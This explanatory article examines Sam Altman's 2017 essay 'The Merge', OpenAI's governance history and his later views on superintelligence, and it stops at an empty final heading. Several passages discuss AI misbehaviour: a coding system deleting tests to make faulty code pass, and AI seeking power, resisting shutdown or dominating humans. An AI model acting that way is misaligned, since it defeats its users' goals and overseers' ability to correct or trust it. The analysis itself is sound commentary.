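# Sam Altman's idea of a human-AI merge and OpenAI's conduct

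## What are OpenAI, superintelligence and the idea of merging with machines?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It makes ChatGPT, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman, one of its founders, has been its chief executive since 2019. In December 2017, he published *The Merge*, a short essay on his personal blog about what people can hope for once machines become smarter than they are. He wrote that humans and machines should join, calling this "probably our best-case scenario". He left the method open, counting both electrodes in the brain and a very close friendship with a chatbot as ways to merge.

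### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, and OpenAI has used more than one. Its charter, a statement of principles issued in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system would meet this definition if firms could hand it the work of their accountants, programmers and lawyers for months at a time and get better results than the staff had produced. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely, as systems "generally smarter than humans". A machine might meet the second definition but not the first if it could reason better than any professor but do none of the physical work that makes up a large part of the economy.

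Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than both people and AGI in nearly every field. AGI could replace a drug company's chemists one for one, while a superintelligence might find in a week medicines that would take the whole profession decades. No accepted test distinguishes AGI from superintelligence.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks a coding system to get a faulty program through its tests, and the system deletes the tests. It has followed the wording of the request, but the program is still faulty. A colleague who reads the code will notice. The worry is that no human could follow a superintelligence's work closely enough to notice such failures.

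Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much compute as the typical user. Every company has a limited supply, and chips being used to answer customers cannot train the next model or run safety experiments at the same time. Dividing up compute is therefore one of the clearest ways an AI company sets its priorities.

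Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI builds better versions of itself and each version speeds up the next. For example, a model might find a way to train its successor at half the cost. The successor could then be larger for the same money, and might find two more savings of that size. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". OpenAI now expects at least the first part of it soon. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. It adds that alignment is a hard research problem, and that its researchers will need AI systems to help them solve it. This puts OpenAI in an awkward position, because using AI for research also shortens the time left to solve alignment.

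### Where the idea of a merge came from

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. For example, a transhumanist would welcome not only treatments for the diseases of old age but also a drug that kept people healthy to 150. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in a 1957 essay. Merging with machines is one of several transhumanist hopes, and Altman's essay also mentions another, genetic enhancement.

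One technology often discussed as a route to a physical merge is the brain-computer interface, a device that reads or alters brain activity to link a person to a computer. A paralysed patient with electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement can steer a cursor by imagining moving a hand. The electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons, and software trained on the patient's earlier attempts turns the pattern into a direction on the screen. Such a link carries a few simple commands, whereas a merge in any strong sense would need one that carried thoughts in both directions.

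Mind uploading, so far hypothetical, would mean copying a person's mind into a computer. Its proponents imagine scanning a brain in enough detail to record every neuron and connection, then running a working model of it on a computer. Philosophers disagree about whether the result would be the same person or a new one with the original's memories, and anyone who counts on uploading for human survival has to take a position on this.

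Three writers did most to combine these ideas into a picture of the future. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described uploading in *Mind Children* (1988). In his thought experiment, a robot surgeon simulates a conscious patient's brain one layer at a time. The patient checks that each simulated layer behaves as the tissue did, and the surgeon then removes the tissue, until only the simulation remains. Moravec also expected robots to inherit the world as humanity's offspring, an early form of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the singularity, after the physicists' term for a place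 where the known laws break down, because nobody could foresee what would come after it. One route he listed was to connect people and computers so closely that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent, which he thought would be easier than building a separate AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted the singularity for 2045. He expected microscopic robots in the bloodstream to connect brains to computers, after which the machine part of each person's thinking would grow until it far exceeded the biological part.

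Of the three, Kurzweil is closest to Altman, because in his version people avoid being overtaken by machines by merging with them. The idea was already familiar in Silicon Valley by 2017. Elon Musk, who then co-chaired OpenAI with Altman, had co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink the year before. Altman has since used the old terms in a milder sense. Vinge expected a rupture, but Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". A slow merge is harder to test for than a sudden one, because almost any growth in people's reliance on computers could be taken for a stage of it.

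### OpenAI and Altman's place in it

Altman, Musk and a group of engineers and researchers announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. The founders wanted the nonprofit to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OODA Loop, *OpenAI artificial intelligence chaired by Elon Musk and Sam Altman*, 2015). Altman and Musk were co-chairs and also donors. Together, the donors committed $1 billion and expected OpenAI to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years, according to the copy of the announcement in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015).

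Altman was also president of Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. As co-chair of OpenAI, then a research nonprofit, he had influence over its strategy and money. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, ran the laboratory from day to day. This was still the arrangement in December 2017, when Altman wrote *The Merge*. He was not yet OpenAI's chief executive, and it would be a mistake to read the essay as company policy.

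Musk left in 2018, as Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* recounts. In its charter, which dates from the same year, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty, the legal term for an obligation to put someone else's interests first, was to humanity. It also made the unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

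Staying at the front of AI was expensive, and in 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever gave the need to raise more capital as a particular reason. Investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

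Altman left the presidency of Y Combinator that year and became OpenAI's chief executive. He had already spent months seeking investment from Microsoft, which became OpenAI's first big corporate investor. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells the story from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Several Microsoft executives were ready to invest, but Bill Gates had objections. OpenAI showed him an AI that played video games and a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, and neither impressed him. He wanted a research assistant that could read books, grasp scientific concepts and answer questions. The nearest thing OpenAI had was GPT-2, an early language model, so its researchers began training a larger one, partly to win him over. Microsoft invested $1 billion. If Hao's account is right, a prospective investor's wishes helped to push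 OpenAI towards the kind of system that became ChatGPT.

As chief executive, Altman answered to the nonprofit's board, which had the legal power to dismiss him. The board did so in November 2023 but agreed four days later to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left.

OpenAI adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025. Its profit-making arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must by law advance its stated mission and consider everyone its business affects, as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the company at that date, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold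 over fifteen years.

The ceiling on returns disappeared, a bigger change than it may sound because OpenAI had cited the ceiling as a safeguard. In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, along with the charter's promise to help a rival, among the features that tied the company's incentives to a good outcome.

Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the nonprofit remains in charge and now has far more money to pursue its mission. The Foundation does appoint every director of the company and can replace them at any time. However, the two boards began with nearly the same members. The Foundation had eight directors, Altman and seven independent members, and all except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the safety and security committee. A second director was to leave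 the company's board within a year. Altman can be outvoted on either board, but most of the people who can overrule the company, including him, also direct it.

Musk sued, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Altman and OpenAI replied that they had never promised to keep it a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had filed too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Because the verdict was based on the late filing, it did not settle whether they had made such a promise.

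By late 2026 OpenAI was one of the most valuable private companies in the world. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) put its annualised sales at $50 billion and its commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the current rate, so OpenAI has to keep growing quickly to meet its commitments. In June it filed confidentially for a stock market listing. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety and alignment, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). The company now plans to list in 2027.

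Altman published a new set of principles in April 2026. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), an article on the German technology site heise, compares them with OpenAI's charter and finds less about AGI and long-term risk and more about prosperity and the concentration of power.

Altman remains chief executive, but several senior people left over the summer, including the heads of ethics and of safety (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Brockman, now president, took over much of what they had run. Parekh's *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (2026) summarises a report in The Verge that Brockman directs daily operations and answers only to Altman. A decision at OpenAI in late 2026 may therefore be Brockman's as easily as Altman's, so tracing it to an essay Altman wrote nine years earlier takes some care.

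OpenAI's motives are also hard to identify. Altman counted friendship with a chatbot as a kind of merge, and OpenAI makes its money from a chatbot, but a company whose chief executive had never thought about merging would want to sell one too. The best evidence that Altman's picture of humanity's future affects what OpenAI does will come from cases where money and competition would have led the company to act differently, or where Altman himself gave the merge as his reason.

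## What did Altman argue in his 2017 essay?

Altman wrote *The Merge* at the invitation of Medium, a publishing site, and it fills about two pages. He opened with a favourite topic of conversation in Silicon Valley, the year in which humans and machines will merge. Most guesses, he reported, fell between 2025 and 2075. His own argument runs through the paragraphs that follow, in no strict order. Arranged as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

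1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI that is smarter than they are.
2. They probably cannot stop this, because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow.
3. If two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will come into conflict.
4. Humans and superhuman AI will both want to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond".
5. One team whose members all cared about each other's well-being would have no such conflict.
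6. A merge would make humans and AI one team.
7. A merge is therefore "probably our best-case scenario".

Altman assumed that an AI would want to dominate, and he did not explain how merging would make anyone care about anyone else. He stated the rest of his argument more or less explicitly.

Altman also guessed that humanity can either work out what a successful merge looks like or be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer starts. It loads the operating system, hands over control and has nothing more to do. Altman claimed only that a merge is the best available outcome, which could be true even if a merge were unlikely.

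### What counts as a merge

Altman argued in 2017 that the merge had begun a few years earlier. As evidence, he said that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He thought the merge might later take other forms, such as brain electrodes or friendship with a chatbot.

MIT Technology Review's *The AI mind merge vision that Silicon Valley won't give up* reports that Altman had given a similar range, including uploading, at an event in London that spring. Musk had a particular device in mind, a mesh of electrodes in the brain. He considered speech, at about 40 bits per second, "ridiculously slow" compared with computers. Altman cared less about the method, as long as "we're one thing" and it is "not us versus AI".

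Alex Hudson, who responded to the essay on his website on 7 December 2017, thought Altman had used the word "merge" too broadly. Hudson wrote that if using tools counted, the merge would already have started in crows. Someone who measures a gap with a laser instead of a tape is only using a better tool. Many adults trust a calculator with sums they could not do by hand.

The philosopher Émile Torres, one of Altman's harshest critics, agrees with him on this point. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) describes students as building AI into their own minds when they leave their critical thinking to chatbots. If the chatbots disappeared, Torres suggests, these students might feel it as a kind of reversible brain damage. This at least offers a test, which is whether the person could still do the work without the machine. But adults who cannot do long division would fail it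 too, which raises Hudson's calculator example again.

Hudson proposed watching for other signs, in particular technical progress made without human involvement, such as the discovery of new materials, software that improves itself to get more out of existing chips, and machines that invent their own manufacturing methods. These are easier to check than a claim about how feeds affect people, and OpenAI now expects AI to set the pace of AI research within a few years. However, they are signs that machines can manage without people, which is closer to the bootloader outcome than to a merge.

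Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, defends the broad meaning of "merge" in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He treats the merge as a spectrum and compares AI to writing. Writing let people keep track of a long chain of reasoning for the first time, which changed how they thought without any device in their heads. Glasses or earphones that read brain signals might do the same. The comparison works well for AI as a tool, but less well for the AI in Altman's argument, which, unlike writing, has aims of its own.

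Altman's argument looks stronger than it is because he uses "merge" so broadly. His evidence that the merge has begun is people's use of phones and social media feeds, but a merge that could prevent a struggle between species would have to bind humans and AI far more closely. People's dependence on their phones is therefore no reason to expect peace with a superintelligence.

### Can anyone stop superhuman AI?

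Some things that physics allows, such as cities on the sea floor, have never been built because nobody has had enough reason to build them. Companies and governments do have reasons to build AI, and each fears that another will build it first. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a case for not building AGI at all, accepts that such a race is hard to end. Stopping companies peacefully would take government intervention, and stopping countries would take "unprecedented international coordination". Hyperdimensional argues that governments would have to go even further. They would have to be ready to use force anywhere in the world to police software that anyone can copy for free, or else put every AI data centre under a global authority or destroy it.

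All this makes a halt difficult and unlikely, which is roughly what "probably cannot be stopped" means. But that is a judgement about politics, and Altman's appeal to the laws of physics does little to support it. Those laws also don't determine timing, since an invention that is bound to come eventually could take ten years or two hundred.

Altman ended the essay by calling for worldwide coordination. He wrote that such coordination "doesn't happen quickly, and we need it for this", but he didn't say what the world should agree on. If governments could agree on how humanity should merge with machines, they could presumably also agree to build the machines more slowly, and twenty extra years might be enough to find something better than a merge.

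Altman can consistently hold that superhuman AI will arrive whatever anyone does and that coordination would make its arrival safer, if coordination means influencing how it arrives. After 1903 nobody could have stopped aeroplanes from spreading, yet governments agreed on who may fly them and where. But Altman gave no reason why an agreement on AI shouldn't also cover the pace of development.

### Would an AI want to dominate?

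In London, Altman had said that if AIs and humans both want to be the dominant species and try to enslave each other, it is "a recipe for conflict every time". By December, he wrote largely as though both sides would want to be dominant.

The usual reason for expecting it is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI asked to cure cancer would benefit from having money and computers, and it couldn't finish the job if someone switched it off. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion that such a machine would keep acquiring resources without limit and so come into conflict with human needs.

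Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that what would be useful to an agent is a poor guide to what it will do. Money would help Thorstad, a philosopher, with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A struggle for the planet would require an AI that wants power so much, and cares so little about the consequences, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds no good argument that AI systems will generally be like that. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It said it would not, because the aim was to reduce suffering. A chat answer is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave with real power, but it does suggest that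 a machine can understand the unstated limits people attach to a goal.

Tarsney (2025) gives Altman some support. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses decision theory to formalize the idea of instrumental convergence. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea but thinks it may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the kind Altman was writing about. His premise therefore describes a serious danger, but he needed to argue for it.

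Even if the danger is real, the fork leaves out a third possibility, an AI that does not want to dominate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game. Humans choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. The outcome depends on Δ, the amount the AI would gain by fighting instead of cooperating. When Δ is below zero, trust and cooperation are stable, since neither side can do better by changing its own choice. When Δ is zero or more, trust is no longer stable, because humans who expect an attack have a reason to strike first. Peace therefore requires an AI that prefers it and humans who can tell that it does, but it does not require a merge. One way to aim for such an AI is Russell's proposal to build a machine that is uncertain about what people want, so that it defers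 to them and lets them turn it off.

Altman could answer that he had not left this out. His phrase "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else" fairly describes an aligned AI living among people, and a chatbot that was a true friend might be such an AI. This is the most charitable reading, and it makes his conclusion hard to dispute. But it also makes the merge another name for solving alignment, so the merge would not require electrodes.

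### Does closeness give shared interests?

The merge would add something if joining people to machines were itself a way to align the machines with people. Strad, a recent graduate who works in technology, expresses this hope on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that if AI became part of us, its motives would be tied to ours more strongly than programming could achieve. The idea has some merit, because a system that could not outlive its user would have a reason to keep the user alive.

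If phones were the start of the merge, Altman's own examples suggest that closeness gave software more influence over him without making it serve him better. A phone is about as close to its owner as a device can be without surgery, yet its feeds are optimized for targets set by their makers. Altman wrote that he had a very hard time resisting what the algorithms wanted him to do. In a footnote, he added that he was angry and unhappy more often, and was chasing "the dual dopamine hits of likes and outrage". An implant would carry information faster, but its software could still be optimized for someone else's targets.

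Mutual need might hold the team together instead. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, tests this with a model in which humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. Suppose that AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that by Mohseni's formula people need a quarter of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose too that a quarter is enough to keep human labour and institutions going.

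An AI that does not care about people will give up a quarter of the resources only if it would lose more than a quarter of its productivity without them. Once θ reaches 0.75, no division of resources leaves both people better off than before AI and the AI better off than it would be alone. From then on, people can keep their old standard of living only if they can still threaten the AI with serious losses, or if it cares about them for their own sake. If the AI's appetite for resources has no limit, the care required approaches perfect alignment as the AI grows more capable. Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less and less, and does not derive this from the model. AI could continue to depend on people if new tasks for humans kept appearing.

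Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, are a biological example of a real merge. They descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside other cells. Most of their genes later moved into the host's nucleus, and as Mohseni points out, this put the host in control. The example shows that very unequal partners can stay together for a very long time on terms that suit the stronger one. Hudson recognized this difficulty in 2017, when he remarked that Altman's idea "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them".

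### The unmerged and the outgrown

Even if merging works for those who try it, some people will refuse and others will not be able to afford it. Altman's reasoning about two species would then apply to the merged and the unmerged. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) raises the prospect of conflict when some people refuse to become cyborgs, and Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* predicts that the billionaires who control the technology would keep it from the poor. Even Ball, who hopes the merge succeeds, worries about this most. He wants people to be able to opt out but is not sure they can.

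Altman's belief in a gradual merge partly answers the worry that merged and unmerged people would come into conflict. Companies sold phones to nearly everyone because it was profitable, and no war broke out between people with phones and people without. If the merge spread the same way, people would be attached to the technology to many different degrees, with no clear border between two camps. A merge that required brain surgery would spread less evenly.

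A team that included everyone would raise the opposite worry, because someone would have to bring in the people who refused to join. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) likens Altman's "one team" to the Borg, the cyborg collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs every species it meets. Belonging to one species also probably wouldn't be enough to prevent conflict, since humans already do and still fight wars. The care Altman mentioned would keep the peace, and people can care about others who are quite unlike them.

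Another problem is that AI keeps improving and the brain does not. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) predicts that the human part of a cyborg will become "nothing but a bottleneck". If an engineer had an implant that worked a thousand times faster than she did, it would lose most of its advantage whenever it waited for her approval, and a rival firm that dropped the approvals would win the contract.

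*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) offers a more hopeful view. It separates technologies that replace parts of the brain from those that add to it, such as interfaces or extra tissue grown from stem cells. It argues that additions can keep growing because the brain's own limits affect them less. With an interface, though, the machine is the part that grows, so the human share of the whole still shrinks.

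A better defence is that the human part may only have to choose the goals. The owner of a shipping company can direct it without knowing how to steer a ship, and choosing a destination once a year doesn't slow the ships down. Ball adds that people know a great deal they have never put into words, and that a machine might get this knowledge only through a close connection with them. Both points give the human half a role, but neither ensures that the machine half will keep following instructions once it has learned what it needs, so the merge again depends on alignment.

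### Enslavement, uploading and Nectome

Uploading would deal with the bottleneck more directly, because a simulated brain could in principle run on ever faster computers. Altman had discussed uploading with Tad Friend of *The New Yorker* more than a year before the essay. Friend's profile of him came out in October 2016 as "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online (Lashinsky 2016, *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*).

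In the profile remarks quoted by Truthdig, Altman said that the merge had begun and was "our best scenario". He said that without one there would be conflict, in which either "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He called uploading brains into the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and added, "I'd love that." He also said that "we need to level up humans", because he expected their descendants either to take over the galaxy or to end all conscious life.

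Altman had already stated the core of the argument in 2016, with less hedging. His remarks that year also show that he found uploading attractive for himself, though he treated it as an extreme form of the merge, calling it "full-on-crazy." He described a world with no merge at all, in which AI might enslave humans or humans might enslave AI. He said nothing about individuals who decline, so Truthdig goes too far in reporting that, according to him, people who choose not to merge will be enslaved. Torres makes the broader charge that Altman's best case would itself mean the end of humanity.

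In March 2018, MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"* reported that Altman was one of 25 people on the waiting list of Nectome, a company developing a way to preserve brains. Nectome planned to connect terminally ill clients to a heart-lung machine and, while they were under anaesthetic, pump embalming chemicals into the arteries of the neck. This would kill them but keep the connections between their neurons intact, in the hope that scientists could one day upload their minds. The service was not yet on sale, but a place on the waiting list cost $10,000, fully refundable. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," said Altman, who was pretty sure it would be possible in his lifetime.

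Within weeks the MIT Media Lab ended its research subcontract with Nectome. Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*, reports that the lab did so because neuroscientists did not know whether any method could preserve all the molecules involved in memory and the mind, or whether anyone could ever recreate a person's consciousness. In 2026 the AI alignment researcher Max Harms, in *Nectome*, objected to the phrase "mind-uploading service" because the company only preserves people who are already dying and leaves any uploading to others. Harms, an enthusiast who bought two preservations, reported that spring that Nectome had not yet carried out the procedure on a client.

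Altman had only put down a refundable deposit for a place in Nectome's queue for brain preservation, although Torres and Truthdig both write that he signed up to have his brain uploaded or digitized when he dies. Y Combinator, which he still ran, had invested $120,000 in Nectome, so he may have made the deposit partly to support one of its companies. It was a private decision, unlike OpenAI's later investment in the brain-interface company Merge Labs. Together with his remark about the cloud, the deposit is good evidence that he took uploading seriously.

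*The Merge* is about how living people can avoid a conflict with superhuman AI, which Altman expected sooner than most people did. Brain preservation has little to do with that argument. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who supports brain preservation, told MIT Technology Review that mapping a brain's connections might be possible in 100 years. A client who died before then would be in storage during the dangerous period.

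## What has Altman said about superintelligence since then?

Altman wrote two blog posts about superhuman AI in early 2015, before *The Merge* and before OpenAI existed. Since 2023 he has returned to the subject every year, often in OpenAI's name. In most of these texts he fears that people could lose control to machines, but his remedy keeps changing. He has recommended government regulation, merging with AI, limiting how fast it improves, giving everyone access to it and, since November 2026, limiting how much smarter than people it may become.

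### The 2015 posts

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, posted in February 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought such a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than through malice. This worry rests on instrumental convergence, an argument he left out of *The Merge* two years later. He also wrote that if humans were no longer the fittest species, their disappearance would in a sense be evolution working as designed. But as a human, he wrote, "I feel we should fight it".

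*Machine intelligence, part 2* followed in March and called for government regulation. Altman suggested that beyond a certain point developers should have to work on computers cut off from any network, and that software should need a person's approval before each round of self-improvement. His last proposal was a long-term plan for living alongside such machines. He thought the most optimistic version was some kind of human-machine merge, which nobody had worked out yet.

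Altman therefore already favoured merging in 2015, but as a distant hope that depended on safeguards coming first. In the 2017 essay he focused on the merge and dropped the safeguards, apart from a general call for coordination.

### A speed limit in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Altman's views on AI risk had a large audience. In an interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC in January 2023, he said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". A month later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that some people in the field thought such risks were fictitious, but that OpenAI would operate as if they were existential. He suggested that the leading developers might at some point agree to limit how quickly they increase the compute used for new models.

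In May he told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Six days later he, Brockman and Sutskever published a fuller plan, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit the annual growth in AI capability. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. It would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, restrict their use and demand audits. Companies and open-source projects below that level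 would not need licences or audits.

A yearly limit of this kind slows AI progress but doesn't cap how capable AI can eventually become. If the agreement allowed AI to double in capability each year and it did, AI would be about a thousand times as capable after ten years, even with every developer complying.

*Governance of superintelligence* also addresses why anyone should build superintelligence, given the danger. It argues that superintelligence would bring great prosperity, and that stopping it would be risky and very difficult. Because the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying, a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. These reasons gave Altman a better case for his 2017 premise that superhuman AI probably cannot be stopped. In 2017 he used that premise to argue for merging with AI, whereas the later paper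 uses it to argue for inspections and does not mention merging.

At the end of the month, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the statement.

### The Gentle Singularity

Over the next two years Altman became more optimistic about superintelligence and less supportive of regulation. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". In May 2025 a senator asked him what would happen if the United States copied Europe and made developers get government approval in advance, and he said it would be disastrous. He had proposed licensing to the Senate two years earlier.

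A month later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff had started. He described the help AI researchers were already getting from AI as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. In the same essay, he wrote that the merge happens slowly. He imagined that a breakthrough in materials science might lead to fast brain-computer interfaces a year later. He expected that many people would go on living much as before, while some would decide to "plug in".

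In 2025, Altman treated plugging in as a personal choice. This is a significant change from 2017, because anyone who declines stays outside the "one team" that was supposed to prevent a conflict. To keep people safe, he instead proposed that developers first solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

Altman gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI. They are very good at keeping people scrolling because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. In 2017 he had cited the same feeds as evidence that the merge was under way.

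### From spreading power to keeping control

In the first half of 2026 Altman wrote mainly about who would control superintelligence. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described two possible futures, one in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralized way. He much preferred the second and promised to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". In this picture the danger comes from humans fighting over AI. But he also expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment or safety problems before going further, and he could imagine trading some of people's freedom to use AI for more resilience against its risks.

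Altman was still talking about human enhancement. That same month *The New Yorker* quoted him as saying that people should "crazy uplevel". Ten years earlier he had told the magazine, in almost the same words, that humans needed to level up. On 1 May he posted about building tools that "augment and elevate people". That description could apply to a notebook, so the post alone is little evidence of his views on merging.

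In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan for the company, *Built for broad benefit*. They rejected a fully automated world as unfulfilling and dangerous. People would keep the job of "deciding what is worth doing", which is similar to the goal-setting role that defenders of the merge give to the human half of a cyborg. But the plan doesn't involve joining people to machines. OpenAI would offer everyone a "personal AGI", a separate system that works for its owner. Altman and Pachocki also revived the 2023 proposal for an international body. They wanted it to be able to slow frontier development when necessary, because companies and countries find it hard to escape the pressure to compete.

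By August he was putting the point in terms of control, telling the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" and that society and the model would evolve together, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). *The Merge* also described co-evolution, in which AI changes people and people then improve the AI. He presented this in 2017 as a stage on the way to a union, but in 2026 he used it to argue that society should have time to choose what AI becomes.

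He still took care not to sound alarmed. At a summit of technology ministers in early September, he described OpenAI as "the pragmatic centrists", who avoid both blind optimism and doomerism, according to Axios (2026). He said AI had gone better so far than people had expected, but the challenge was getting harder. Less than two weeks later, he argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Also that month, he asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards for the most advanced AI, and in October he told OpenAI's staff about three possible endgames.

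That autumn, Altman criticised an idea that people in Silicon Valley call handover or handoff, in which AI gradually takes over the decisions in every important institution. On 18 November he appeared with Brockman at the DealBook Summit, a *New York Times* event. *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he called handing control to AI, whether by accident or design, a "terrible idea". A fuller account in Ukrainian, *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the two men disagreed only about how to prevent it, and that Brockman thought monitoring AI systems would need new technology.

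In early November, Altman posted on X that OpenAI opposed any future in which people only do the tasks that AI decides to reward. O'Shei (2026), a software developer, replied in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* that such a future had already arrived. He argued that programmers who refuse to use AI tools will be outperformed by colleagues who use them and lose promotions to them, and that OpenAI profits from every increase in use. He is right that people have little choice when the penalty for refusing is heavy. However, the pressure he describes comes from employers and markets, which people can still regulate, while Altman was worried about a point after which they no longer could.

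Rivalry may also have made Altman's language sharper. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays an observer's view that some of Altman's remarks were thinly veiled jabs at Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Axios had reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei rejected the description, and Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, finds that Amodei's denial matches what he has said elsewhere. Even if Altman's remarks were jabs, they could still be sincere, since he worried about losing control before Anthropic existed.

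### The November 2026 proposal

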